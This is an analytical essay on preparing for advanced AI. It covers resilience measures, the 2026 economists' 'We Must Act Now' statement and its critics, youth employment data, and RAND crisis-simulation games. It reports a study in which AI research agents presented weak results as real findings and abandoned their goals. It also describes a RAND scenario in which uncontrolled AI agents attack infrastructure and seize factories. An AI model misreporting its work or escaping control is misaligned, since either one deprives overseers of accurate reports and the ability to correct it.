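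Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which is close to preparation. They consider three groups of measures no-regret:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building up technical expertise in government, research on risks and openness about how companies develop AI
- setting up early warning systems, reports of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers

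They also favour open models and more competition between developers, but acknowledge that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. Changing course may not be possible with open models, because a government can stop new releases but can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Waiting is therefore more valuable before releasing the most capable open models than before adopting policies that a government can easily reverse.

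*AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply from 2026, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, a wish the reply's author admits to sharing. That may explain the essay's popularity, but it is not evidence about AI. Tests of what AI can do in research are more useful.

### AI research by AI in 2026

The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted that each leading American AI company would soon have an effective workforce of tens of thousands, and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI.

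AI has done best at research tasks that a computer can score, where an agent can try many changes and keep whatever raises the score. Fortune (2026) reported that Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, left an AI agent to improve a model overnight. The agent ran 37 experiments and raised the model's performance by 19%. Agents have also beaten human experts at training small language models quickly.

Open-ended research has no such score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model the main questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results.

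The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had tested good ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts. These systems found many of the same faults, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same problems.

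Some AI-written papers had already passed peer review, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because reviewers often disagree and a developer can submit many papers and report only those accepted. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

The study by Kirgis and colleagues has weaknesses. It covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the answers and may have preferred their own methods. Kapoor and Narayanan were among the researchers and had a stake in the forecast they were testing, but the team published the reviews for others to examine. Developers have also released stronger models since then. AI can produce original research in some fields, as the attack on HAWK showed, although that result was easy to check.

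These findings fit a large but limited speed-up. If engineering takes 60% of the time in an AI research project and AI does it instantly, the project takes 40% as long, so research goes 2.5 times faster. Research can't go faster than that until AI also helps choose questions and recognise dead ends. In mid-2026 AI was not yet doing this reliably in AI research, but a better model could change that quickly. The study is therefore better evidence about AI's abilities in mid-2026 than about how much time governments have left.

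### Where the two sides agree

Both pairs want more technical expertise in government, officials who know how to use AI, better information about its risks, and AI tools for people who defend against cyberattacks and disease. Both also fear that a few companies or governments will gain too much power. MacAskill and Moorhouse want many parties to keep access to the best AI, and they warn that merging AI development into a single project could concentrate power.

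The two sides disagree most about slowing AI down. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and its allies could build a large enough lead to slow down safely at the most dangerous moment. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have many competing developers and many regulators.

A government can start on the shared measures without deciding which side is right about how fast AI will advance. But two sides with such different expectations are most likely to agree on mild measures. Their agreement is a good sign that these measures are worth having, though it doesn't show that the measures would be enough in an intelligence explosion. Training civil servants to use AI, for example, would not stop a coup by someone with an automated army.

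### Adapting to AI that has already spread

Much of what both sides recommend is adaptation, which *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines as reducing the harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has it. Bernardi and colleagues do not reject limits on AI itself, but they expect them to become less effective as costs fall. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

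They describe three points at which society can interrupt the path from a harmful use of AI to serious damage. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive, defence stops it from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage if it does succeed. For example, if terrorists might use AI to attack a power grid, avoidance could include international agreements to track and prosecute them. Defence could include AI that finds and repairs security flaws before the terrorists use them, and remedy could include backup power for hospitals and rehearsed plans for restarting the grid.

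These layers work best together. Suppose avoidance prevents half of all attacks, defence stops 80% of the rest, and backup power halves the damage from those that succeed. Only 5% of the original damage remains. If the defence fails completely, the other two layers still keep the damage down to 25%.

Bernardi and colleagues also describe a cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, puts it into practice and checks whether it worked. They define resilience as the ability to keep doing this. The cycle can be slow. Countries took decades to act on the dangers of smoking, for example. If technology moved ten times faster, a five-year cycle would span fifty years' worth of progress at today's pace. Shortening the cycle is therefore one way to prepare, and it would be useful however fast technology moves.

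Bengio and colleagues found that efforts to build resilience to AI are "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, while software for detecting AI-generated content is at an early stage. For most measures, there is little evidence that they work against harm from AI. One measure may also depend on another. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because blocked roads and railways kept staff from getting to work.

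Bengio and colleagues also found that known spending on resilience is small compared with investment in AI. Britain's AI Security Institute awarded grants worth up to £4 million in total, and Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million fund. By contrast, pledges for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, total $500 billion over four years. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but resilience is only one of the causes it will support. Companies have limited reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits other people, so governments may have to fund more of it.

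Governments would need better evidence as well as more money, because a measure is no-regret only if it works. A course on recognising fake videos is a waste if it fails to help people spot them, whether or not an intelligence explosion comes. Governments could try the course in a few schools and compare the pupils with those elsewhere before paying for it nationally. They can't test emergency plans this way, but they can rehearse them, as the research organisation RAND has done for an economic crisis caused by AI.

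## The economists' statement of July 2026 and its critics

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published the statement "We Must Act Now". They warned that AI could transform the economy far faster than earlier technologies did and called for preparation to begin at once. Other economists refused to sign, some because the statement named no policy and some because they saw no harm that needed a response. By December, US employment figures still showed no widespread job losses, although employers were hiring fewer young people for work that AI does well.

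### What the signatories agreed on

The signatories of the four-sentence statement say that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years. They think this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with both large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards. They want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to understand these effects and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people.

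Stanford Digital Economy Lab's press release, *We Must Act Now* (2026), lists the statement's organisers as Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Tom Cunningham of METR, a group that tests what AI systems can do. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* reported that nearly 2,000 people had signed within days. They included Paul Krugman on the left, Tyler Cowen and the historian Niall Ferguson on the right, and Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) noted that some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed.

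The most surprising names were Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, Nobel laureates at MIT who had long played down the threat to jobs. According to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see*, Acemoglu still doubts AI will advance as fast as its promoters claim, but recent progress has worried him. He thinks that automating office work the way robots automated factories, only faster, would badly hurt the people affected.

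The signatories proposed no policy, budget or new institution. They also gave no probability for the transformation and no date by which its effects should be visible. Nor did they make clear what kind of action they wanted. An "institution" could be a retraining system, which is preparation, while a "guardrail" could be a licence requirement, which is restriction. The 1964 memorandum on automation did list programs and prices, so critics could judge each one.

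In *On the strategic function of anodyne statements*, the political scientist Dave Karpf called the text about as bland as a document can be. He thought its force came from combining an urgent title with famous names. Agreement on such general wording gives a government little help in choosing a policy, but it does show that economists with very different politics, including some former sceptics, now consider a rapid transformation possible.

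### Korinek's case against waiting

When the statement came out, Korinek gave the main argument for acting early. He said that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, but "AI may give us only a few years". He argued that governments cannot improvise institutions in the middle of such a change, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

His reasoning compares the time needed to prepare a response with the length of the transformation. Suppose a retraining system takes five years to build, jobs disappear at an even pace, and clear evidence of the losses appears a quarter of the way through. In a twenty-year transformation, the evidence appears in year 5 and the system opens in year 10, in time for half the affected workers. In a four-year transformation, the evidence appears in year 1 and the system opens in year 6, two years after the last job is lost.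 Even if the government is equally alert in both cases, the faster transformation raises q, the chance that the warning comes too late, in the rule for choosing between acting now and waiting.

A critic can accept this arithmetic and still dispute how fast the change will come. The economist Brad DeLong wrote that each big wave of technological change since 1870 has taken about 30 years. He thought this one might take 10, but he was not convinced that it would. If it takes 30, a government could wait for good evidence and still build most of what it needs.

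Korinek also made waiting look worse than it has to be by contrasting action with waiting for "certainty". Few of his opponents ask for certainty, and a government can act on partial evidence. The practical disagreement is about how much evidence each measure should require.

Korinek has a possible conflict of interest. *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) reports that he is on leave from the University of Virginia to lead Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI. This is a reason to check his claim about speed against other people's evidence, but it doesn't affect whether institutions take years to build.

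### Cochrane: acting before knowing what to do

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine, and he blamed those who steered nuclear power for destroying it.

Cochrane developed the argument in a podcast for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Under economists' standard test for regulation, its advocates should identify a market failure, show how a rule would correct it, and consider how the rule itself might fail. Cochrane thought the signatories had skipped all three steps. He expected governments to slow AI down to protect existing businesses, as they often do with new technology. AI companies might welcome this, because they have spent enormous sums on their models and would benefit from rules that kept newcomers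 out. A regulator with the power to approve chatbots before release would also be tempted to censor them.

Instead, he would deal with problems "in real time if and when they occur", as people did with aircraft safety. Past technologies destroyed many jobs, but workers found others. He also warned that laws making it hard to fire people discourage employers from hiring, which makes it harder for displaced workers to find new jobs.

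Cochrane's objection is strong against restrictions, especially ones that would be hard to undo, but weaker against preparation, because officials can build a faster benefit system without knowing what AI will do. His aircraft example also differs from the case that worries Korinek. Each early crash harmed relatively few people, and engineers learned something from it before the next one. Sudden destabilisation would hit many sectors at once, leaving much less time to learn from mistakes.

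Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model includes a possible example of the market failure Cochrane asked about. In the model, firms lay off too many workers because each firm bears only part of the resulting loss in spending. Nobody has shown that this is happening in the real economy, and Cochrane could reasonably ask for such evidence before a government taxed or limited automation.

The signatories had partly answered him in advance. Michael Spence, a Nobel laureate at New York University, said that uncertainty about the size and timing of AI's effects was a reason for an "all hands on deck" effort. That is a good argument for research and flexible measures, but uncertainty is also a reason to wait on measures that are hard to reverse, because later information may show they were a mistake.

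DeLong made a smaller complaint, that the phrase "act now to understand" gets the order wrong. He wanted thought first, then rough agreement, then action, but said he might still have signed.

### Smith: an unnamed action and an impossible task

Noah Smith (2026), who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, made two objections in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*. He compared the statement to the politician's fallacy: we must do something, this is something, therefore we must do this. He also argued that if the organisers later published specific proposals, people would associate the original signatories with them, and he was unwilling to lend his name to policies he had not seen.

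Other critics expected politicians to fill the gap themselves. *A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions* predicted that they would ignore the statement's careful wording and hear only its urgency. It gave the example of the European Union's 2016 data protection law, which was meant to protect consumers but also increased market concentration. American politicians had already proposed a moratorium on data centres and a tax on AI output.

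Smith's second objection was that steering AI towards complementing workers is practically impossible. Inventors do not know how businesses will use their inventions, especially general-purpose ones. In 1765 James Watt could not have predicted most uses of steam power. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, predicted that it would soon replace radiologists, but hiring and salaries in radiology rose. Smith therefore expected any panel that tried to favour job-creating AI to hand out rewards and penalties more or less at random. He also asked who would choose the panel. In *This is something*, the economist David Henderson accepted the signatories' first two points but thought that "steer" sounded like government control.

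Acemoglu had helped revise the statement and would not have signed the first version. He defended steering as the most important part of the statement. He argued that AI companies are already choosing a direction, because their pursuit of artificial general intelligence amounts to "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". In his view, a government that declines to steer leaves that choice to them. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who signed, said that people should make the choices collectively and democratically, but this principle does not specify a procedure for doing so.

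Smith is right that nobody can reliably sort inventions into helpful and harmful ones beforehand. But some forms of steering don't require this. If a tax system taxes a firm more for employing a person than for buying software that does the same work, removing the difference changes the firm's incentives without anyone having to predict which software will replace whom. Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), recommends tax systems that neither favour nor impede automation too much in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026). This is much more modest than redirecting AI research, which Acemoglu wants and Smith mainly attacks.

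### McAfee: respond quickly, but do not govern in advance

Andrew McAfee has studied technology and work with Brynjolfsson for 15 years, and they co-founded a company that helps organisations understand how AI is changing them. He wanted to sign the statement but decided not to because of its last clause. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, he objected to what he called upstream governance, which means building rules and institutions for effects not yet seen. He argued that the effects may turn out to be small, that existing institutions may cope, and that some new rules will be bad. He recalled the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments, and wondered how many of its signatories still thought the pause would have been a good idea.

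McAfee published his own version of the statement. He kept the warning that shocks might come quickly and the call to understand them. In place of the clause about steering, he asked leaders to build "the capabilities needed to respond quickly and effectively".

This is close to preparation as defined at the start, and it brings McAfee nearer to Korinek than his refusal to sign the statement suggests. A government has to build the ability to respond in advance, because staff, software, data and legal powers take time to put in place. If McAfee accepts that, he also accepts some spending before any harm is visible, and he disagrees with Korinek mainly about rules for the technology itself.

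His approach depends on governments being able to respond fast. One reader pointed out in a comment on his article that, after more than ten years, the US federal government had still done little about social media's harm to children. If slow politics is the obstacle, a response that legislators have approved beforehand will help more than better data and more staff.

### The case for waiting until harm is clear

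Mani Basharzad went further than McAfee. His article *We Need to Do Nothing About AI*, written for the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market organisation, argued that governments should do nothing "until there is clear evidence of widespread economic harm". He thought the signatories had made extraordinary claims and hedged each one with the word "could". A much-cited survey, for example, recorded what employers expected to happen to entry-level jobs within five years, not what had happened. He blamed weak youth employment in Britain on government policy, including higher payroll taxes and large increases in the minimum wage. He also feared that early rules would stifle innovation and protect established companies.

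Waiting has a good record in some cases. In 1964, a government that waited for clear evidence of mass technological unemployment would have avoided preparing for something that did not happen. Waiting also works well for measures that take effect quickly, such as cash payments.

Basharzad's rule takes no account of how long a response takes. It applies fix on failure to the whole economy, where it has the same weakness as in systems that must not stop even briefly. He also expected results too soon when he wrote that the predicted effects should already be visible in employment and productivity figures. The signatories were talking about what more powerful AI might do over the following ten years, so normal figures in 2026 don't refute them. His summary of their third point left out the call to understand AI's effects, which even McAfee supported. Someone who wants to wait for clear evidence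 has particular reason to fund the research that would provide it.

### The national figures in late 2026

Smith, Cochrane and Basharzad all used the good job market of mid-2026 as evidence. Smith noted that Americans aged 20 to 24 and 25 to 54 were about as likely to have jobs as before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

The figures for November 2026 were harder to interpret. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in a month when economists had expected 90,000 new ones, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), and the Labor Department lowered its figures for September and October by 78,000. Yet unemployment fell to 4.0% because people had left the labour force, which had shrunk by 1 million in a year, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). One economist called the report "awesomely strong"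 because it suggested that almost everyone who wanted a job had one, but others were alarmed.

A shrinking labour force can hide unemployment, as "The Triple Revolution" complained in 1964, but it could hide only a limited amount here. The US labour force is about 170 million people, so 4.0% is about 6.8 million unemployed. If the missing million had all stayed and failed to find work, the rate would have been about 4.6%, still lower than in 1964. Many of them had probably retired or left for other reasons unrelated to AI. The monthly job count is also an estimate with a margin of error of more than 100,000, so the reported fall of 6,000 may not have happened.

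Investment in AI also supported some employment, helping manufacturing gain 13,000 jobs in November. National totals combine such gains with any losses elsewhere, so they show whether harm is widespread but could easily hide harm to a small group.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of harm to such a group comes from Brynjolfsson, who also organised the statement. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do, then tracked employment in each group by age.

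Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found no widespread job losses. Total employment in their sample had grown by about 6% since November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. They therefore report that young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest, up from 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

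The gap came mostly from employers hiring fewer people, so it does not mean that 19% of these young workers lost their jobs. It can grow even if nobody is out of work. Suppose each group starts with 100 young workers, and five who would have become programmers become electricians instead. The groups then have 95 and 105, a gap of almost 10%, though total employment hasn't changed. Such moves could help explain why Smith saw no fall in overall youth employment.

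AI may not have caused the whole gap. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in a summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging somewhat before generative AI, and that the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, while employment is flat or rising in those where people use it to assist workers. Higher interest rates alone would not obviously produce this pattern.

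SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain. The US Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) found that new graduates from the most exposed degree subjects were 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first and earned 13% less, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Worse first jobs could be a serious problem for young people without changing the unemployment rate much.

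Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, doubts that "exposure" means much. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Slok compared five ways of measuring it, some based on what people use AI for and others on what AI could do. The measures differed most for the jobs people worry about most, such as telemarketing, tax preparation and writing. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues report that their result holds under several measures, which answers part of this criticism.

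Slok's own study, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), reached a different conclusion. It followed 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of how people use Anthropic's Claude, and found 6.7% lower real wage growth in the most exposed occupations but no detectable effect on employment. The two employment results are compatible, since an average over workers of all ages can hide a fall among the youngest. The pay results conflict, because the Stanford team found that employers adjusted hiring, not base pay. Until someone explains the difference, neither study is a secure basis for an expensive program.

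### Hiring at firms that adopt AI

Smith, McAfee and Basharzad all cited evidence that firms adopting AI hire more than other firms. The evidence seems to contradict the idea that AI replaces workers, but such comparisons are hard to interpret.

Successful firms may be more likely both to buy AI and to hire, so the growth may have come first. Adopters can also grow by taking customers from rivals. For example, one firm might adopt AI, cut its prices and hire 10 people, while its competitors lose business and shed 15. A study comparing the firms would show the adopter ahead by 25 jobs, although the industry lost 5. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues add that firms may change their hiring before they adopt AI, because they expect to need fewer people, and that researchers often measure adoption badly.

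The comparison is still some evidence against large direct replacement so far. If AI were already allowing most adopters to run with far fewer people, their payrolls would probably be shrinking despite these distortions. But the comparison can't show how AI is affecting total employment.

### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. Raimondo, who had signed the statement, co-founded RAISE US. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the jobs were missing because employers had not hired people, rather than because they were laying people off.

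Unemployment figures may not give a warning of this, because someone who never gets a first office job may take a job in a shop or stay at university instead. Surveys of job losses miss such people too. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers from the summer of 2026, in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and about 9% said AI had helped them get a promotion. Respondents could not report jobs that employers had decided not to advertise.

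The estimate of 1.5 million depends on how many white-collar jobs there would otherwise have been. The researchers projected the growth of 2005 to 2019 forward, which gives about 33.4 million jobs, and subtracted the actual 31.9 million. If underlying growth had slowed after 2019 by a quarter of a percentage point a year, for reasons unrelated to AI, the expected number would be nearly 600,000 lower, which is more than a third of the gap. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

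The timing also suggests that AI is only part of the explanation. Employment in finance, information and business services began to fall in late 2022, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026). ChatGPT came out at the end of that November, too late to have started the decline. But output in these sectors kept growing while employment fell, as one would expect if firms were learning to do more with fewer people. A weak economy would more likely have reduced both.

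### The IMF's reading and other forecasts

Georgieva wrote in October that "so far, there is no apparent impact on the job market", but that work was changing and the change would probably accelerate. IMF researchers had found that demand for workers in occupations highly exposed to AI had fallen by about 10% in Asia and the Pacific, while demand had grown for people who could use it. Her summary fits the American evidence fairly well, since overall job figures look normal but hiring is changing.

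Her growth forecast is much more modest than the signatories' scenario. She expects AI to add perhaps half a percentage point a year to world growth over the next decade, which would leave the world economy about 5% larger than it would be otherwise. That would be very welcome, but far short of a second Industrial Revolution. The two views could both be reasonable, because the signatories were describing a possibility and she was giving a central estimate. But a government that plans around the larger change should know that the IMF does not expect it.

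The Wall Street Journal surveyed 16 leading economists in June 2026, a month before the statement. Half expected AI to cause no net change in the number of jobs, five expected net losses and three expected net growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Five out of 16 is 31%, but with so small a sample, the share of all economists expecting losses could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 59%, even if the 16 had been chosen at random.

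The 31% is also the share of economists who expected net losses, not the probability they gave to such losses. If all 16 had put the chance of losses at 30%, they might all have answered that they did not expect any, and a reader who took the share for a probability would have concluded that the risk was zero. The question was also about the number of jobs, not how fast they might be lost. Ten million people could lose their jobs in two years and find new ones within ten, which would be a severe disruption with no net change in jobs.

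Two other widely reported figures have a similar limitation. *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million American workers (range 6 to 16 million) may have to change occupation over the next decade. Only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining, which leaves more than 9 million who would need more help. The range reflects different speeds of automation, but McKinsey doesn't estimate how likely each speed is. In September, Anthropic published three scenarios, which *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reported under a headline about losing those jobs within four years. A scenario describes what would follow from certain assumptions and doesn't show how likely they are.

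A government needs p, the probability of the shock, to use the rule for choosing between acting now and waiting, but none of these figures provides it. In a more useful survey, many economists would estimate the probability that, say, US unemployment will rise by 3 percentage points within two years because of AI, and researchers would later check those estimates against what happened.

### Why quiet figures say little about a threshold

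Defenders of early action respond to the good employment figures by arguing that harm may appear only after AI passes some threshold, and that the figures will look normal until then. *Organizing Intelligence* describes one such mechanism, in which machine-run firms suddenly outcompete human-run ones.

A simpler mechanism works within a single job. If an accountant's work consists of ten tasks and AI learns them one at a time, a firm still needs accountants after AI has learned nine. It may hire more if cheaper accounts attract enough new customers. Once AI can do the tenth task reliably and cheaply, the firm needs no accountants. Someone who watched only employment would see nothing wrong until then. The boom in radiology that Smith cited is as consistent with this mechanism as with his own view that AI complements radiologists.

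Normal job-market figures are still evidence, but mainly against warnings that AI will displace people gradually. Suppose that a few years ago someone considered three possibilities, with the invented probabilities in the table. A normal job market in 2026 would be unlikely if AI displaces people gradually, but expected if it displaces them suddenly after a threshold or does no lasting harm.

| Possibility | Probability before | Chance of normal figures in 2026 | Probability after seeing them |
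|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual displacement | 40% | 20% | 12% |
| Sudden displacement after a threshold | 20% | 95% | 28% |
| No lasting harm | 40% | 100% | 60% |

The total chance of harm falls from 60% to 40%, so Smith is right to find the figures reassuring. But the chance of sudden displacement rises slightly, because the figures make the main alternative less likely. Sudden displacement is also the possibility that matters most to a government deciding whether to build something with a long lead time.

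This reply is flawed because people can use it forever. If normal figures fit the threshold view and bad figures would confirm it, no figures can count against it. The automation forecasters whom Brozen criticised in 1966 had been in that position for 17 years.

A time limit changes this. If the person in the table says that the threshold, if it exists, is equally likely to come in any of the next ten years, the 28% should fall to about 16% after five more normal years and to zero after ten. If the person instead keeps moving the ten-year period forward, the probability never falls, and the claim no longer depends on evidence. The organisers of the statement set a ten-year period for AI to become more powerful, but no period in which the economic effects must follow.

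It also helps to state the threshold. A defender could predict that once AI handles a whole customer service job more cheaply than a person, employment in that occupation will fall by half within three years. If AI reaches that point and employment stays steady over those three years, the prediction has failed, at least for that occupation.

Critics can make their view impossible to disprove in the same way. Basharzad did not say how much harm would count as widespread. Someone who blames each bad figure on interest rates, then on degree subjects and then on pandemic hiring can never be proved wrong. The Stanford team updates its figures every month, so both sides could make predictions in advance and check them. If the gap for young workers keeps widening by about four percentage points a year, it will reach roughly 23% by the middle of 2027. A critic who thinks the cause is temporary should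 expect the gap to narrow and could predict when.

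## RAND's exercises on an economic crisis caused by AI

None of the forecasts in the economists' dispute gave a usable probability of a sudden shock. RAND, an American research organisation, instead ran games in which it told groups of officials, executives and others that an AI crisis had already begun, and asked what they would do. In November 2026, RAND researchers reviewed 26 of these games and concluded that the disruption could outpace every tool the US government has. Such games are an inexpensive way to find missing plans and powers, but they can't show how likely the crisis is.

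### How a game works

In a tabletop exercise, players talk through an invented emergency and decide how to respond, without moving any people or equipment. RAND runs its games on a platform called Infinite Potential. The games are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, though researchers disagree about the definition. RAND treats AGI as hypothetical.

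In each exercise, 10 to 16 players meet for two hours with a facilitator and need no preparation, according to *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). In some games they play senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the president. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (Society Speaks, 2026) describes a game in which they play leaders from those fields. Players don't have to imitate real people. Someone playing the Treasury secretary, for example, only has to speak for the Treasury's interests.

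Each game has two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the players on the crisis, and they discuss their aims, their options and the likely consequences. In the second, the scenario moves forward, the crisis usually worsens, and the players decide again. The facilitator then asks them to judge their first answers. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to ask what someone could have done earlier to prevent or soften it.

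Notetakers record the questions that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wanted, and the "playbooks" (prepared response plans) they lacked. They also record what a discussion implies. For example, if players spend twenty minutes arguing over whether the Treasury may send out money without a new law, a notetaker might record that a lawyer could settle that question before any crisis.

Because the games are short, RAND can repeat them with many different groups. Rich Girven, one of the researchers, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year and more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to 13 or 14 players a game. RAND has now run hundreds of games, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

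### What players said about an economic crisis

*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma et al., 2026) reviews the 26 games. They took place between April 2025 and May 2026 and used two scenarios, "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society."

In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers very quickly and overwhelm existing safety nets. Many of these workers would need retraining at once and would join the kind of queue that Levy Yeyati modelled. The review also covers a period in which people might stop accepting the authority of institutions and engineers might lose control of the technology while the economy was failing.

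Sytsma and his co-authors conclude that the disruption "could outpace every tool the government currently has to respond". Such a broad conclusion is little help in deciding which tool to improve first, because tools are slow for different reasons. A central bank can cut interest rates in a day, but the cut may take a year or more to affect hiring. Cash payments may have to wait for a new law but can then go out quickly. In 2020 the US government began sending pandemic payments to households within three weeks of the law that authorised them, although many states' unemployment offices struggled with the number of claims.

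If governments are slow, other organisations may have to do more. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) suggests what they could do, drawing on interviews, earlier research and five RAND exercises. Employers, unions, charities and community groups could plan for workforce transitions, pay for reskilling and give people reliable information about AI. A small company that uses AI could begin by putting a named executive in charge, listing where it uses AI and making sure staff can override important decisions.

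The list of uses costs little to compile and resembles the inventories that organisations made for the year 2000 bug. Reskilling is harder to leave to employers. A firm that pays to retrain people it is about to dismiss bears the whole cost, while their next employer gets much of the benefit. Employers acting alone will therefore probably pay for too little retraining, even if they all expect the crisis.

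### One scenario from start to finish

The Robot Insurgency scenario shows how a game leads to findings. It concerns a cyberattack but uses the same format as the two economic scenarios. RAND ran it four times, beginning in spring 2025.

In the first turn, the players learn that a huge cyberattack has struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players, acting as the president's security advisers, must recommend a response.

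The players' recommendations depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to deter further Chinese action, for instance around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If they thought an AI system was acting on its own, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A wrong guess could have been disastrous, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help.

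Players also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and this uncertainty pushed them towards more aggressive responses. Some considered shutting down vulnerable machines, but they didn't know which machines were most at risk or whether the government could organise a shutdown at all. A shutdown would require a list of the systems in use, working arrangements with the companies that own them, and manual backups.

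The second turn takes place a week later, after investigators have confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and nobody knows what they are trying to do. Many players thought an effective response might now be nearly impossible, so they stressed what the country should have built beforehand. They wanted secure communications, backups for essential services, a detailed response plan and experts who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI system. Many noted that most AI experts work for private companies, so the government might need agreements with AI laboratories.

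Players identified some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of power, water and military systems and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Smith and colleagues call these no-regret responses, but they use the term more narrowly than the definition given earlier, because isolating a data centre would be a damaging mistake if there had been no attack.

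The cause of an economic crisis would be similarly hard to diagnose, as it was in the automation debate of the 1960s. Lower interest rates help more when demand is weak than when workers have skills that employers no longer want. A government that had agreed in advance how to tell these causes apart could choose its response sooner.

### What a game can find

Games are good at exposing gaps because they make people from different organisations work through the same problem. If each group has a 20% chance of noticing a particular missing legal power, the chance that at least one group notices it is 59% after four games and more than 99% after 26. This is a good reason to run many short games with varied players, but the calculation assumes that groups notice things independently, and further games won't reveal a gap that everyone RAND invites would miss.

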